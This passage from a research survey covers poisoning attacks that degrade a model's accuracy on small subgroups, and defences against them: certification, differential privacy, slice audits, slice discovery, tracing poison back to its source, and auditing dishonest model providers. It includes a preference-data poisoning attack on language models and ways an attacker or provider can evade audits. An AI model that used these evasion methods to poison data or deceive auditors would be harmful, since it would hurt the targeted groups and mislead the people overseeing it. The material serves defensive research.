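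Group size mattered more in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022), which predicts incomes from census data. Its main method is exact, so an attacker can flip any prediction it fails to certify. In Wisconsin, where 2.6% of the records came from Black people, and in Oregon, certified rates were much lower for Black people than for White people. In Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the data were more balanced, the gap was minimal. Restricting the attacker to Black people's labels greatly raised the certified rate for White people in Wisconsin but hardly changed it for Black people, so an attacker needed little more than access to the small group's labels to harm that group.

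Research on privacy offers indirect evidence about voting ensembles. In *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, Tran and Fioretto (2023) studied ensembles of models trained on disjoint parts of the data, with random noise added to the vote counts. Inputs near the decision boundary had narrow vote margins, so the noise flipped more of their predictions, and groups with many such inputs lost more accuracy. Narrow vote margins also mean small certificates, although they did not study poisoning.

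### Certificates that look inside the models

A voting certificate assumes that a single poison point gives the attacker full control of a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops that assumption and calculates how many label flips each model can withstand. If each vote takes five flips to turn, turning ten votes takes 50. With robust models, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones.

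This is promising for small subgroups because the limit of 1/(2ρ) members per part no longer applies and each model can learn from more subgroup members. So far the method covers only flipped labels and very wide neural networks, and it may still certify wrong answers.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked records, where an attacker can tamper with links as well as labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends it to language models and also tests an existing attack that promotes a chosen name or topic. The attack altered 10% of the preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer). With "Trump" as the target, its success rate was 35.7% against a single billion-parameter model and 1.5% against a vote of 20 such models.

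That reduction was measured without being certified, because a simple majority vote of 20 models can't certify robustness to more than 10 poisoned points. The attack also wasn't designed to counter the defence. An attacker who expected a vote could try to put enough poison in each part of the training data to corrupt most of the models.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. It applies to training procedures that involve randomness. Let D and D′ be data sets that differ in one record, M the training procedure and S any set of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

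$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small ε makes it hard to tell from the model whether a given person was in the training data. It also limits what one poisoned record can do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee by changing the records one at a time. If δ is zero and the attacker changes r records, the probability of any outcome grows by a factor of at most

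$$e^{r\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 7 records to double the probability of a failure and 24 to multiply it by ten. With 48 records, the average size of the subgroups attacked on UCI Adult, the probability can grow by a factor of about 120. A failure that had a 0.1% chance on clean data could then have a 12% chance, and for any failure that was more likely than 0.8%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained most of their private models at ε = 5, where the bound allows a single record to multiply the probability by 148.

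Private training of neural networks normally uses a δ above zero, which weakens the guarantee further. Ma and colleagues show that when δ is zero, no finite number of changes can reduce the attacker's expected cost to zero if it started above zero. With a positive δ, the bound does not rule this out.

Ma and colleagues also tailored attacks to the private learner. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn. One experiment, on a data set of 310 patients, tried to get a cluster of 10 similar patients with abnormal vertebrae classified as normal. The attack could alter the features of up to 100 records, ten times the number of patients targeted, and it succeeded at ε = 0.1 against both standard ways of adding noise, to the training objective and to the finished parameters. The attacks did less damage than the theorem allows,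 so differential privacy may protect better in practice than the theorem guarantees, or a stronger attack may exist.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that differentially private training lowered accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A gender classifier was already less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, caps the length of each training point's gradient and then adds noise. Rare groups tend to have large gradients because the model fits them badly, so they lose the most accuracy.

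Later work mostly confirms this. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that in small networks, the error due to privacy falls as a group's share of the data rises. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the disparity largely disappears if developers tune the settings for private training instead of reusing those of an ordinary model. Demelius and colleagues tested this on tabular and image data and found that tuning did not reliably remove the disparity, though it could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) prevents the algorithm from setting the maximum gradient length too low, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-served class.

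Such repairs are limited because the privacy bound also applies to honest records. Deleting all m members of a subgroup changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^{mε}. If ε is small enough for this bound to make m poison points harmless, the model is also almost the same whether or not the subgroup was in the data. Tran and Fioretto cite a proof by Sanyal and colleagues that no private algorithm can be highly accurate for minority groups when the data contain a long tail of rare cases.

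## Measuring accuracy slice by slice

None of these training methods guarantees that a small subgroup will come through an attack unharmed. But a developer can still measure how well the finished model serves each subgroup before anyone relies on it. This check, a slice audit, has five steps:

1. Choose the subgroups to check.
2. Gather correctly labelled test cases from each one, separate from the training data.
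3. Estimate the model's accuracy on each slice, with a margin of error.
4. Compare the estimate with a baseline, the accuracy the slice ought to have.
5. Decide whether the difference is large enough to hold back the model or start an investigation.

An audit tests the model's answers, so it can reveal an attack even when the poisoned training data is well disguised. The attacker can still defeat it by choosing a subgroup that the auditor doesn't check, or one with too few test cases to measure accuracy reliably. The audit is also only reliable if nobody has tampered with the test cases.

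### How many test cases a slice needs

Suppose a slice should have accuracy p₀, and the auditor wants to notice if it has fallen to p₁. The slice then needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\text{false}}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\text{miss}}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

test members. The value of z_false sets the risk of flagging a sound slice, and 1.645 corresponds to a risk of 5%. The value of z_miss sets the power, which is the chance of catching a real fall, and 0.842 corresponds to 80%. For a fall from 90% to 75%, this gives

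$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.433}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 32.7$$

so 33 test members are enough for one slice.

An auditor who checked 1,000 slices this way would flag about 50 of them even if the model served every one equally well. The simplest correction divides the permitted risk by the number of slices. That leaves 0.005% per slice, raises z_false to 3.89 and raises the required number of members to 105. (The formula relies on a normal approximation. An exact binomial test at this strict threshold needs around 130.)

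| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Members needed, one slice | Members needed, 1,000 slices | Random test records needed if the subgroup's share is 1%, 1,000 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 862 | 86,200 |
| 80% | 69 | 227 | 22,700 |
| 75% | 33 | 105 | 10,500 |
| 60% | 10 | 28 | 2,800 |

Severe damage is therefore easy to detect once the auditor looks at the right slice. The worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters lost over 50 points of accuracy, and each had about 100 test images, more than enough to detect a drop that large. Detecting moderate damage takes far more data, and an adaptive poisoner who knows the size of the test set can add less poison to keep the damage too small for the audit to detect.

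Picking out the worst slice also exaggerates how bad it is. If 1,000 slices have 100 members each and a true accuracy of 90%, the worst will typically score about 80% by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) deals with this by splitting the test data in half. Its procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. On the first half, it compares the error rates of examples with and without each property, then shuffles the yes-or-no values at random to see how large a difference chance can produce. Properties that pass this comparison must show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on the second half.

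In a test of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions built to have a known weakness, JANUS confirmed a higher error rate on questions that needed a long chain of lookups (65%) than on the rest (7.5%). On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of 48 properties. This is weak evidence that the model has no such weaknesses there, because the samples had only 55 to 75 examples in each half. In simulations that copied the sample sizes of all three tests, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference in fewer than 10% of runs. For JANUS to confirm a difference in 80% of runs, the difference had to be about 36 points in two of the set-ups and 46 in the third. A standard correction for multiple tests gave fewer false reports than JANUS, so the shuffled properties had no clear advantage.

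### Combinations of attributes

Jagielski and colleagues chose their attribute-based targets on UCI Adult by education, race and sex. These attributes have 16, 5 and 2 values in the original data, which makes 160 combinations. Adding four age bands makes 640, so a test set of 10,000 people averages about 16 per combination. A subgroup can also leave some attributes unspecified, as "women over 60" does, and counting these subgroups brings the total to 17 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 1,530 slices.

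The shrinking slices matter much more than the extra tests. Correcting for 1,530 slices instead of 1,000 raises the required number of members in a slice only from 105 to 109. But with a baseline accuracy of 90% and only 16 members in a slice, an auditor could raise an alarm only if the model got at least nine wrong.

Checking one attribute at a time keeps the slices large but can miss the damage altogether. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, but no Black women. A large slice also dilutes damage to a small group within it. If the attacked group makes up a tenth of the slice, a 50-point fall in the group's accuracy lowers the slice's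 accuracy by only 5 points.

Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed auditing every group that a family of rules can define. For a group g and a classifier D, they measure the violation as the group's share of the population times the gap in its acceptance rate:

$$\Pr[g(x)=1]\cdot\big|\Pr[D=1]-\Pr[D=1\mid g(x)=1]\big|$$

The auditor has to find a group for which this exceeds a limit γ. Trying every group is too slow when the family is large, and Kearns and colleagues proved that any faster general method would also solve a hard problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the learner must find a rule that predicts the labels better than chance whenever some rule in the family does.

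The two problems are linked because a group that the model treats differently helps predict the model's decisions. If the classifier accepts half the population but no Black women, we can predict that it will reject anyone we know to be a Black woman. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are populations on which no algorithm can audit the model in polynomial time, even for simple families of groups such as those defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The proof covers acceptance rates and false positive rates. A search for groups with high error rates has the same form, with "the model is wrong" in place of "the model accepts".

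The theorem concerns the worst case, and learning heuristics often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) used ordinary linear regression to search for the worst-treated group on four data sets. The search found substantial violations in models trained to be fair on each attribute separately, except on a data set of law students. But the heuristic may miss a worse group, so the search gives only a lower bound on the largest violation.

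An exhaustive search on data about crime in US communities tested how much the heuristic auditor missed. The search was feasible only because the groups were limited to 400 rules on two attributes. The largest violation was 0.028 in the original model and below 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds of training against the heuristic auditor, so the heuristic had missed nothing large in this small case. On the Adult dataset, training had not settled after 180,000 rounds. All these results were measured on the training data. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) notes that no efficient algorithm is known for the general problem, and offers one with guarantees for a restricted version.

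Kearns and colleagues also weight violations in a way that makes small groups easy to overlook. They multiply the gap in false positive rates by the group's share, counting only people whose correct label is negative. If a group's share is 1% on that count, a violation of 0.0028 still allows a 28-point gap. The weighting makes statistical sense because small groups give noisy estimates, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose a small group.

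### Letting an algorithm find the slices

Slice discovery looks for groups that the model fails without a list of attributes. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss exceeds the population's by some threshold ε:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{slice}] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon$$

The members of a slice should also resemble one another, so that a person can make sense of it. The search uses separate validation data because a large network makes almost no mistakes on its training data.

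Most methods cluster inputs by their representation in a neural network. Clustering on the representation alone groups similar inputs whether or not the model gets them right, so many methods add information about errors. Domino groups similar-looking images that the model gets wrong in the same way. Spotlight searches the representation space for dense regions with high loss. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) clusters text on both its representation and the model's predicted probabilities.

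*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several methods recover known error slices, such as waterbirds on land. For each known slice, it took the ten most typical members of the best-matching discovered slice and counted how many belonged to the known one. The table gives the average share for ordinary networks. GEORGE is the clustering step of the training method described earlier, and HiBug2 searches through combinations of named attributes.

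| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Cats and dogs | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Even these scores overstate how well an auditor would do, because the researchers used the known slices to pick the best match, which a real auditor couldn't do. The ten most typical members of a discovered slice can also be unrepresentative of the rest. On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten belonged to the known slice, but only 5% of the whole discovered slice did. An auditor who measured accuracy on that whole slice would see almost no sign of the problem.

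Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00. It needs training data annotated with named concepts, such as a bird's size, and works only on networks that first predict those concepts and then derive the answer from them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) ask a person to judge whether selected errors belong together. On several slices of toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy using 2 to 10% of the available slice-membership labels.

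For security, the most important measure is how often a method misses a slice entirely, but few evaluations include it. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that a discovered slice may cover only part of a known slice, or several at once, so any count of missed slices depends on how researchers match the two.

### Attackers who use the same clusters

Jagielski and colleagues' stronger attack chose its targets by clustering a network's representations. Some of the resulting clusters have an obvious meaning, but the attack doesn't require one. A cluster might consist of photographs of people of every age, race and sex, taken from the same angle in similar lighting. If a cluster with a 1% share of the data is spread evenly across these attributes, a 50-point fall in its accuracy lowers the accuracy of each attribute slice by only half a point, so no audit based on the attributes or their combinations would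 detect it.

The auditor can respond by clustering the test data in the same way. With 100 clusters, about 15 test examples per cluster are enough to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 40%, even after correcting for 100 tests. But coarser clusters can hide the fall. In Konforti and colleagues' comparison, Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means divided the data into at most 20 slices, so an average slice would hold at least 5% of the data. If a cluster containing 1% of the data fell by 50 points, the accuracy of the slice around it would fall by 10 points or less.

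An attacker can also use finer clusters than the auditor. Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters and found little difference in how well the attack worked. With 400, some clusters had no members in the test set, so no audit on that test set could have measured the damage to them. However, attacking a smaller cluster harms fewer people.

Poisoned slices may be easier to discover than benchmark slices. Konforti and colleagues rank discovered slices by how similar their members are and how consistently the model gives them the same wrong answer. A slice poisoned by flipping labels within a tight cluster should score highly on both, since all the poisoned examples carry the same wrong label. However, they also rank very small slices lower, and an adaptive poisoner could use several wrong labels to make the errors less consistent.

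No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested slice discovery on a model poisoned against a subgroup. The closest evidence comes from Delzer and Bender, who studied misleading correlations rather than attacks. They inferred group labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps showing which parts of each image the model relied on. SpRAy performed poorly when the rare groups were very small or the misleading feature was complex.

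### The missing baseline

Calculating target damage requires a clean model, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

The attack on Black women with a high-school education in the Adult data shows how much it helps an auditor to know a group's accuracy before an attack. At a poison ratio of 2, accuracy for this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. An auditor who knew the first figure could detect the fall with 31 test members, or 97 when checking 1,000 slices. For an auditor who didn't know it, the obvious baseline is the model's overall accuracy, which was 83.7% before the attack. If the attack hardly changes overall accuracy, the gap is 7 points instead of 14.7, and detecting it takes 190 test members, or 656 when checking 1,000 slices. In this experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used only subgroups with 10 to 100 data points.

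Even with enough data, a 7-point gap would not point to an attack, because models trained on clean data often have much larger gaps, such as the 37 points between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. An adaptive poisoner can also avoid creating a gap by targeting a group on which the clean model is unusually accurate. If accuracy for these women had fallen to 83.7%, they would have lost nearly 8 points, and the audit would have shown no gap. Targeting such a group does not necessarily make the attack harder, because Rose and colleagues found no strong link between the clean model's accuracy on a subgroup and the amount of poison needed to damage it.

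An auditor can use an earlier version of the model as a substitute baseline. Running both versions on the same test cases shows which slices have become worse, including those still above average. But the comparison reveals only poison added since the earlier version, and ordinary changes in the data also affect accuracy. The auditor can instead train a second model on a trusted sample. Because the sample is small, this model will probably be least accurate on rare groups, where the auditor most needs a good baseline.

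### Tracing a failure to its cause

A disparity may need fixing whatever caused it, but the right fix depends on the cause. If the training data includes too few members of a group, collecting more from the usual source should help, unless someone is poisoning that source, in which case the new data may be poisoned too.

The defender can use the audit itself to find out, because it produces test cases that the model gets wrong and whose correct labels are known. TRIM lacked this information when it deleted the clean points in the three-cluster example. The defender can use these cases to look for the training points that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

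*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one misclassified input and assumes full access to the model and its training data. It groups training points by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model "unlearn" a group, which approximates retraining without it. If the model still makes the mistake, the method rules that group out. Repeating this narrows the training data down to the points that cause the mistake.

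Working with groups matters because no single poison point has much effect. When Shan and colleagues instead used influence functions, which treat each point separately, to trace a CIFAR-10 backdoor to its poison, precision and recall were both below 69%. Their own method had precision and recall above 96% for three kinds of backdoor attack and three kinds of attack with correctly labelled poison. It also withstood attacks designed to evade it. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most half of the training set.

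Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, don't need a known mistake to start from. They save the model at several stages t of training and measure how closely the gradient gᵢ of each training point lines up with the gradient g of a test input:

$$\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\cdot\frac{g_i^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}}{\lVert g_i^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert g^{(t)}\rVert}$$

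Here η is the step size and b the number of points per training step. Hammoudeh and Lowd's main change to earlier estimators is to divide by the lengths of the gradients. A point that the model already fits well has a tiny gradient, so the earlier estimators assigned it little influence. In one demonstration, they mixed 150 images of handwritten digits into 10,000 photographs. The earlier estimators failed to rank the digits as influential even for test images of digits, while the new ones improved a standard measure of the ranking by up to 25 times. The same correction should help with flipped labels that a large network has memorized.

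Their defence flags test inputs that have an unusual number of highly influential training points, then removes those points. It often found all the poison without removing any clean data, and finding one target usually disabled the attack on nearly all the others. It also worked against an attacker who knew about it and optimized the poison to evade it.

These tests covered backdoors and attacks on chosen inputs, and neither method seems to have a published test on a subpopulation attack. The second method could reduce accuracy on small genuine groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that neural networks can learn a rare case from one or two examples. A rare input that depends on a few honest examples may therefore look like a target, and the defence would delete the examples the model needs. They report that removals had a neutral or positive effect on clean data, but this doesn't show what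 happens to small subgroups.

Traced points also help with the baseline problem, because a person can check them. If most are mislabelled, the disparity probably comes from an attack or a labelling fault, but if the labels are correct, too little data is the more likely cause. For example, when an unpoisoned model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, tracing should lead to genuine photographs of landbirds on land. Deleting those would damage the model without removing any attack.

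Tracing is even more useful with records of where each data point came from, because they can lead defenders to an unreliable supplier or a breached server. In *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) argues that knowing an attacker's goals also lets defenders act outside the machine-learning system. In federated learning, participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace a failure in this setting to the participants responsible, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*.

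### Repairing the model

Once the defender has identified the poison, deleting it usually takes less work than outweighing it with new data. Suppose a subgroup has 50 clean training points and the attacker added 100 with false labels. Lowering the ratio of poisoned to clean points from 2 to 0.5 without deleting anything would take clean data from 150 new members. If the subgroup makes up 0.5% of the population, finding them means screening about 30,000 people. Even at a ratio of 0.5, the four worst-hit face clusters in Jagielski and colleagues' tests without defenses lost an average of 13 points of accuracy.

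The defender still needs new data if the subgroup has few clean points left, and the data should come from a source the attacker can't reach. Before deleting anything, the defender should also count how many clean points the tracing would remove from each subgroup. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends this kind of check for any screening of training data, because false alarms can exclude legitimate records from an unusual subgroup.

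After retraining, the auditor needs fresh test cases from the damaged slice. The old cases helped determine which training points to delete, so the new model may do better on them than on the rest of the slice. Comparing the new model's score on fresh cases with the old model's original score would also be misleading, because the auditor picked the slice for its low score, which was probably partly due to chance. Running the old and new models on the same fresh cases avoids both problems.

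## Auditing when the reference data or the audited party cannot be trusted

A slice audit compares a model's answers with reference labels, so it fails if the labels are wrong or the answers are unrepresentative. An outside poisoner can corrupt the labels by reaching the validation data as well as the training data. A provider can make its model satisfy the audit and behave differently elsewhere.

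A poisoner deceives the organization that runs the model, which wants the audit to succeed, whereas a dishonest provider knows how its model treats people and wants the audit to miss it. Clean labels from the targeted subgroup can expose the damage done by a poisoner, but they don't reveal whether a provider gives auditors the same answers it gives users.

### When the poison reaches the validation data

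Developers often split one data set into training and validation parts, so an attacker who alters labels before the split corrupts both. Suppose the validation part has 200 chest X-rays of children, 40 of which show pneumonia, and the attacker relabels 30 of the 40 as "no finding". A model that reports "no finding" for every X-ray would match 190 of the 200 labels and score 95%, while a perfect model would score 85%. An auditor who compared the two by accuracy would choose the model that misses every case of pneumonia.

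The rate of missed diagnoses is harder to distort. The 10 X-rays still labelled as pneumonia are genuine cases, and if the attacker picked the other 30 at random, the 10 are a fair sample. The failing model misses all of them. This check gets noisier as the attacker flips more labels, and it becomes impossible when no pneumonia labels remain. An adaptive poisoner could also leave only the most obvious cases correctly labelled. But the share of children labelled with pneumonia would still have dropped from 20% to 5%, and an auditor could compare that share with hospital records.

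Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran an attack of this kind on 26,684 chest X-rays from a public pneumonia-detection challenge run by the RSNA, a radiology society. They attacked 17 demographic groups (two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations), one at a time. They relabelled 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the group's pneumonia cases, chosen at random, as "no finding". They altered both the training and the validation data, and monitored training by the loss on the poisoned validation set. They then tested on clean data from the same challenge and from two large hospital collections, CheXpert (191,023 images) and MIMIC (230,711).

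The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of pneumonia patients whom the model classifies as healthy. Among patients aged 0 to 20, this rate rose significantly by the time 75% of the labels were flipped, while the rate for all patients did not change significantly. The group's rate was 4 percentage points below the overall rate with 50% of the labels flipped and 5 points above it with 75% flipped. An attack on women also significantly raised their false negative rate without significantly changing the overall rate.

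Kulkarni and colleagues compared groups by fitting a logistic curve to the difference between the attacked group's false negative rate and the overall rate, as a function of the share of flipped labels. The curve's slope is their vulnerability score. A positive score means that the group's false negative rate rose relative to the overall rate as more labels were flipped. The table leaves out patients over 80, who had only 50 test images.

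| Attacked group | Training images | Score, same source | Score, CheXpert | Score, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,071 | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 10,436 | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Age 0–20 | 1,071 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 4,682 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 8,149 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 4,380 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Male, 0–20 | 638 | 3.16 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
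| Male, 20–40 | 2,597 | 2.19 | 3.24 | 2.41 |
| Male, 40–60 | 4,454 | 2.22 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| Male, 60–80 | 2,631 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| Female, 0–20 | 433 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Female, 20–40 | 2,085 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Female, 40–60 | 3,695 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Female, 60–80 | 1,750 | 2.72 | 1.98 | 2.25 |

The youngest age band was the most vulnerable and the 40–60 band the least, and this was also true of two other network architectures. The order of the sexes reversed with those two networks, where men had the higher score.

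The score is a rough measure of vulnerability. It doesn't count missed diagnoses, and it was low for patients over 80 despite a large gap in their false negative rate. Group size had no significant correlation with vulnerability under this score, but smaller groups were clearly more vulnerable under two alternative scores that Kulkarni and colleagues tried (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89).

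Some attacks also harmed patients similar to those targeted. Poisoning data from the 20–40 band raised the relative rate of missed diagnoses in the 0–20 band, with a score of 1.93. Poisoning data from young male patients also harmed young female patients (2.45). Poisoning data from young female patients harmed young male patients (1.99) but apparently not the young female patients themselves. The apparent lack of harm may be noise, because the test set had only 137 images of young female patients.

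### What "undetectable" means here

Kulkarni and colleagues call an attack undetectable if it lowers the group's performance without affecting overall performance. They add a stronger version for groups that the clean model serves better than average. At some point between 50% and 75% of labels flipped, the 0–20 band's false negative rate must equal the overall rate. An attacker who stopped there would leave no gap between the groups, so an auditor would need a clean baseline to detect the drop in performance.

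Under either version, an audit could still find the damage. An auditor with clean test labels and a reliable earlier figure for the group's missed-diagnosis rate would see that rate rise. "No significant change" is also weak evidence that the damage is invisible, because the comparisons rest on five training runs. Women make up 44% of the training images. If they make up the same share of pneumonia patients, a 10-point rise in their missed-diagnosis rate raises the overall rate by 4.4 points.

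The best data for exposing the attack would be X-rays from the same source, labelled by someone outside the poisoned process, with enough pneumonia cases in the attacked group. Data from other hospitals would also have revealed most of the attacks, as the table shows. They would have missed the attack on children, because CheXpert and MIMIC contain no paediatric patients and the few people they list in the 0–20 band resembled the 20–40 band in the tests.

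Independent labels can also be faulty. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) notes that large X-ray collections increasingly take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, and calls for careful audits of those labels. A gap between subgroups also doesn't by itself point to an attack. The same paper found that models trained on three public collections underdiagnosed female, Black, Hispanic and younger patients without any attack. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 points in underdiagnosis on MIMIC between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

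Kulkarni and colleagues recommend recording patients' demographics, analysing subgroups and collecting more diverse data, but they did not test any defence. *Towards Fair Medical AI* tested one, the debiasing described earlier. A simple classifier correctly guessed a patient's sex from the representations 99.4% of the time before debiasing and 64.7% after, so an adaptive poisoner could still use some of that information.

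### Checking a provider's answers against private labels

When a provider is dishonest, the auditor has to judge whether its answers are genuine as well as fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies what an auditor can gain from knowing the task. It defines the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect from an honest provider. The auditor accepts a provider only if its answers have a demographic parity gap of zero, which is the paper's criterion for fairness, and are consistent with a model in this set.

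The auditor's prior has to stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that at least one model is both fair and consistent with the prior, since otherwise the auditor would know the result in advance. A provider that knows the prior can therefore always give answers that pass both tests, so a public benchmark offers no protection when used as the prior.

In the proposed defence, the auditor keeps a private set of labelled cases, counts how often the provider's answers disagree with the labels, and becomes suspicious if the count exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, the expected models form a ball of radius τ around the true labels, and the fair models form a flat surface at distance δ from those labels. If the true labels are perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor has no chance of catching a provider that makes the smallest change needed to look fair. If δ equals τ, the auditor always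 catches it. These results assume that an honest provider's answers always fall inside the ball and that every point in the ball is equally likely.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues don't analyse group size, but their geometry shows its effect. If the labels give groups of n₀ and n₁ people positive outcomes at rates that differ by D, the distance is

$$\delta = D\sqrt{\frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0+n_1}}$$

For 1,000 people and a difference of 20 points, δ is 3.2 if the two groups are the same size but only 0.9 if one has 20 members. δ falls because closing the gap takes 100 changed answers in a group of 500 but only four in a group of 20. If an honest model makes 100 errors on the 1,000 cases, four more will not stand out.

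In experiments on employment data from Minnesota and on CelebA, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the whole gap. The auditor then set the threshold at the error rate of the best available model and used between 100 and 5,000 cases. For smile recognition, an easy task, the gap a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three set-ups, a provider could still hide some of the gap. Honest models make more errors on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement.

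The private labels are also reference data, so an outside poisoner who reached them could make an honest provider look dishonest.

### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents R²esPIR, a protocol that hides from the provider which cases the auditor checks. The provider first answers a large set of candidate cases and commits to those answers with a cryptographic digest. The auditor then picks a random subset of the cases and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, which reads database entries without revealing which ones. One retrieval from a one-gigabyte database takes about 0.12 seconds.

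The benefit comes from the number of answers a provider would have to falsify. Let d be the true demographic parity gap, ε the largest gap the auditor allows, and n_min the size of the smaller group in the audit. If the provider knows the audited cases, hiding the excess takes at least

$$m \ge (|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

false answers. For a balanced audit of 400 people and an excess of one percentage point, that is two answers. With R²esPIR, the provider has to work on the smaller group in the whole candidate set, which has N_min members, and to leave a margin for the luck of the draw. It will pass with probability at least 1 − β if it falsifies

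$$m = \left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\beta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

answers, provided the gap is large enough to leave room for that margin. The theorem gives a number that is sufficient, so it doesn't prove that a provider with fewer false answers would fail.

The auditor catches false answers with k check cases whose genuine answers it already knows. If a share s of all answers is false and each check case escapes recognition with probability q, the chance of detection is

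$$1-(1-qs)^k$$

Godinot and colleagues calculated this for a provider that hides half its gap, with 50 check cases and q = 0.8. Each pair lists the figure for an ordinary audit first, then the figure for R²esPIR.

| Data and groups | Smaller group's share | True gap (points) | False answers needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34.1% | 16.4 | 39 → 156 | 67.9% → 90.0% |
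| COMPAS, gender | 19.0% | 14.8 | 20 → 79 | 44.0% → 68.4% |
| Credit default, gender | 39.6% | 2.8 | 38 → 152 | 20.2% → 36.4% |
| Credit default, age | 36.7% | 2.7 | 34 → 134 | 18.3% → 32.9% |
| Credit default, education | 17.9% | 4.4 | 27 → 107 | 14.8% → 27.2% |
| Credit default, marriage | 45.5% | 0.9 | 14 → 56 | 8.0% → 15.3% |
| Hate speech, language | 8.3% | 0.8 | 7 → 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

In all seven cases, the margin in the formula is larger than the permitted gap, so no number of false answers meets the theorem's condition. The second figures behind these gains also assume a provider that removes its whole measured gap. A provider that only reduced the gap to the permitted level would falsify the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check cases would catch it just as often. But it would fail the fairness test about half the time, because the random subset often shows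 a slightly larger gap than the candidate set. To lower that risk, it would have to falsify more answers, which would make the check cases more likely to catch it.

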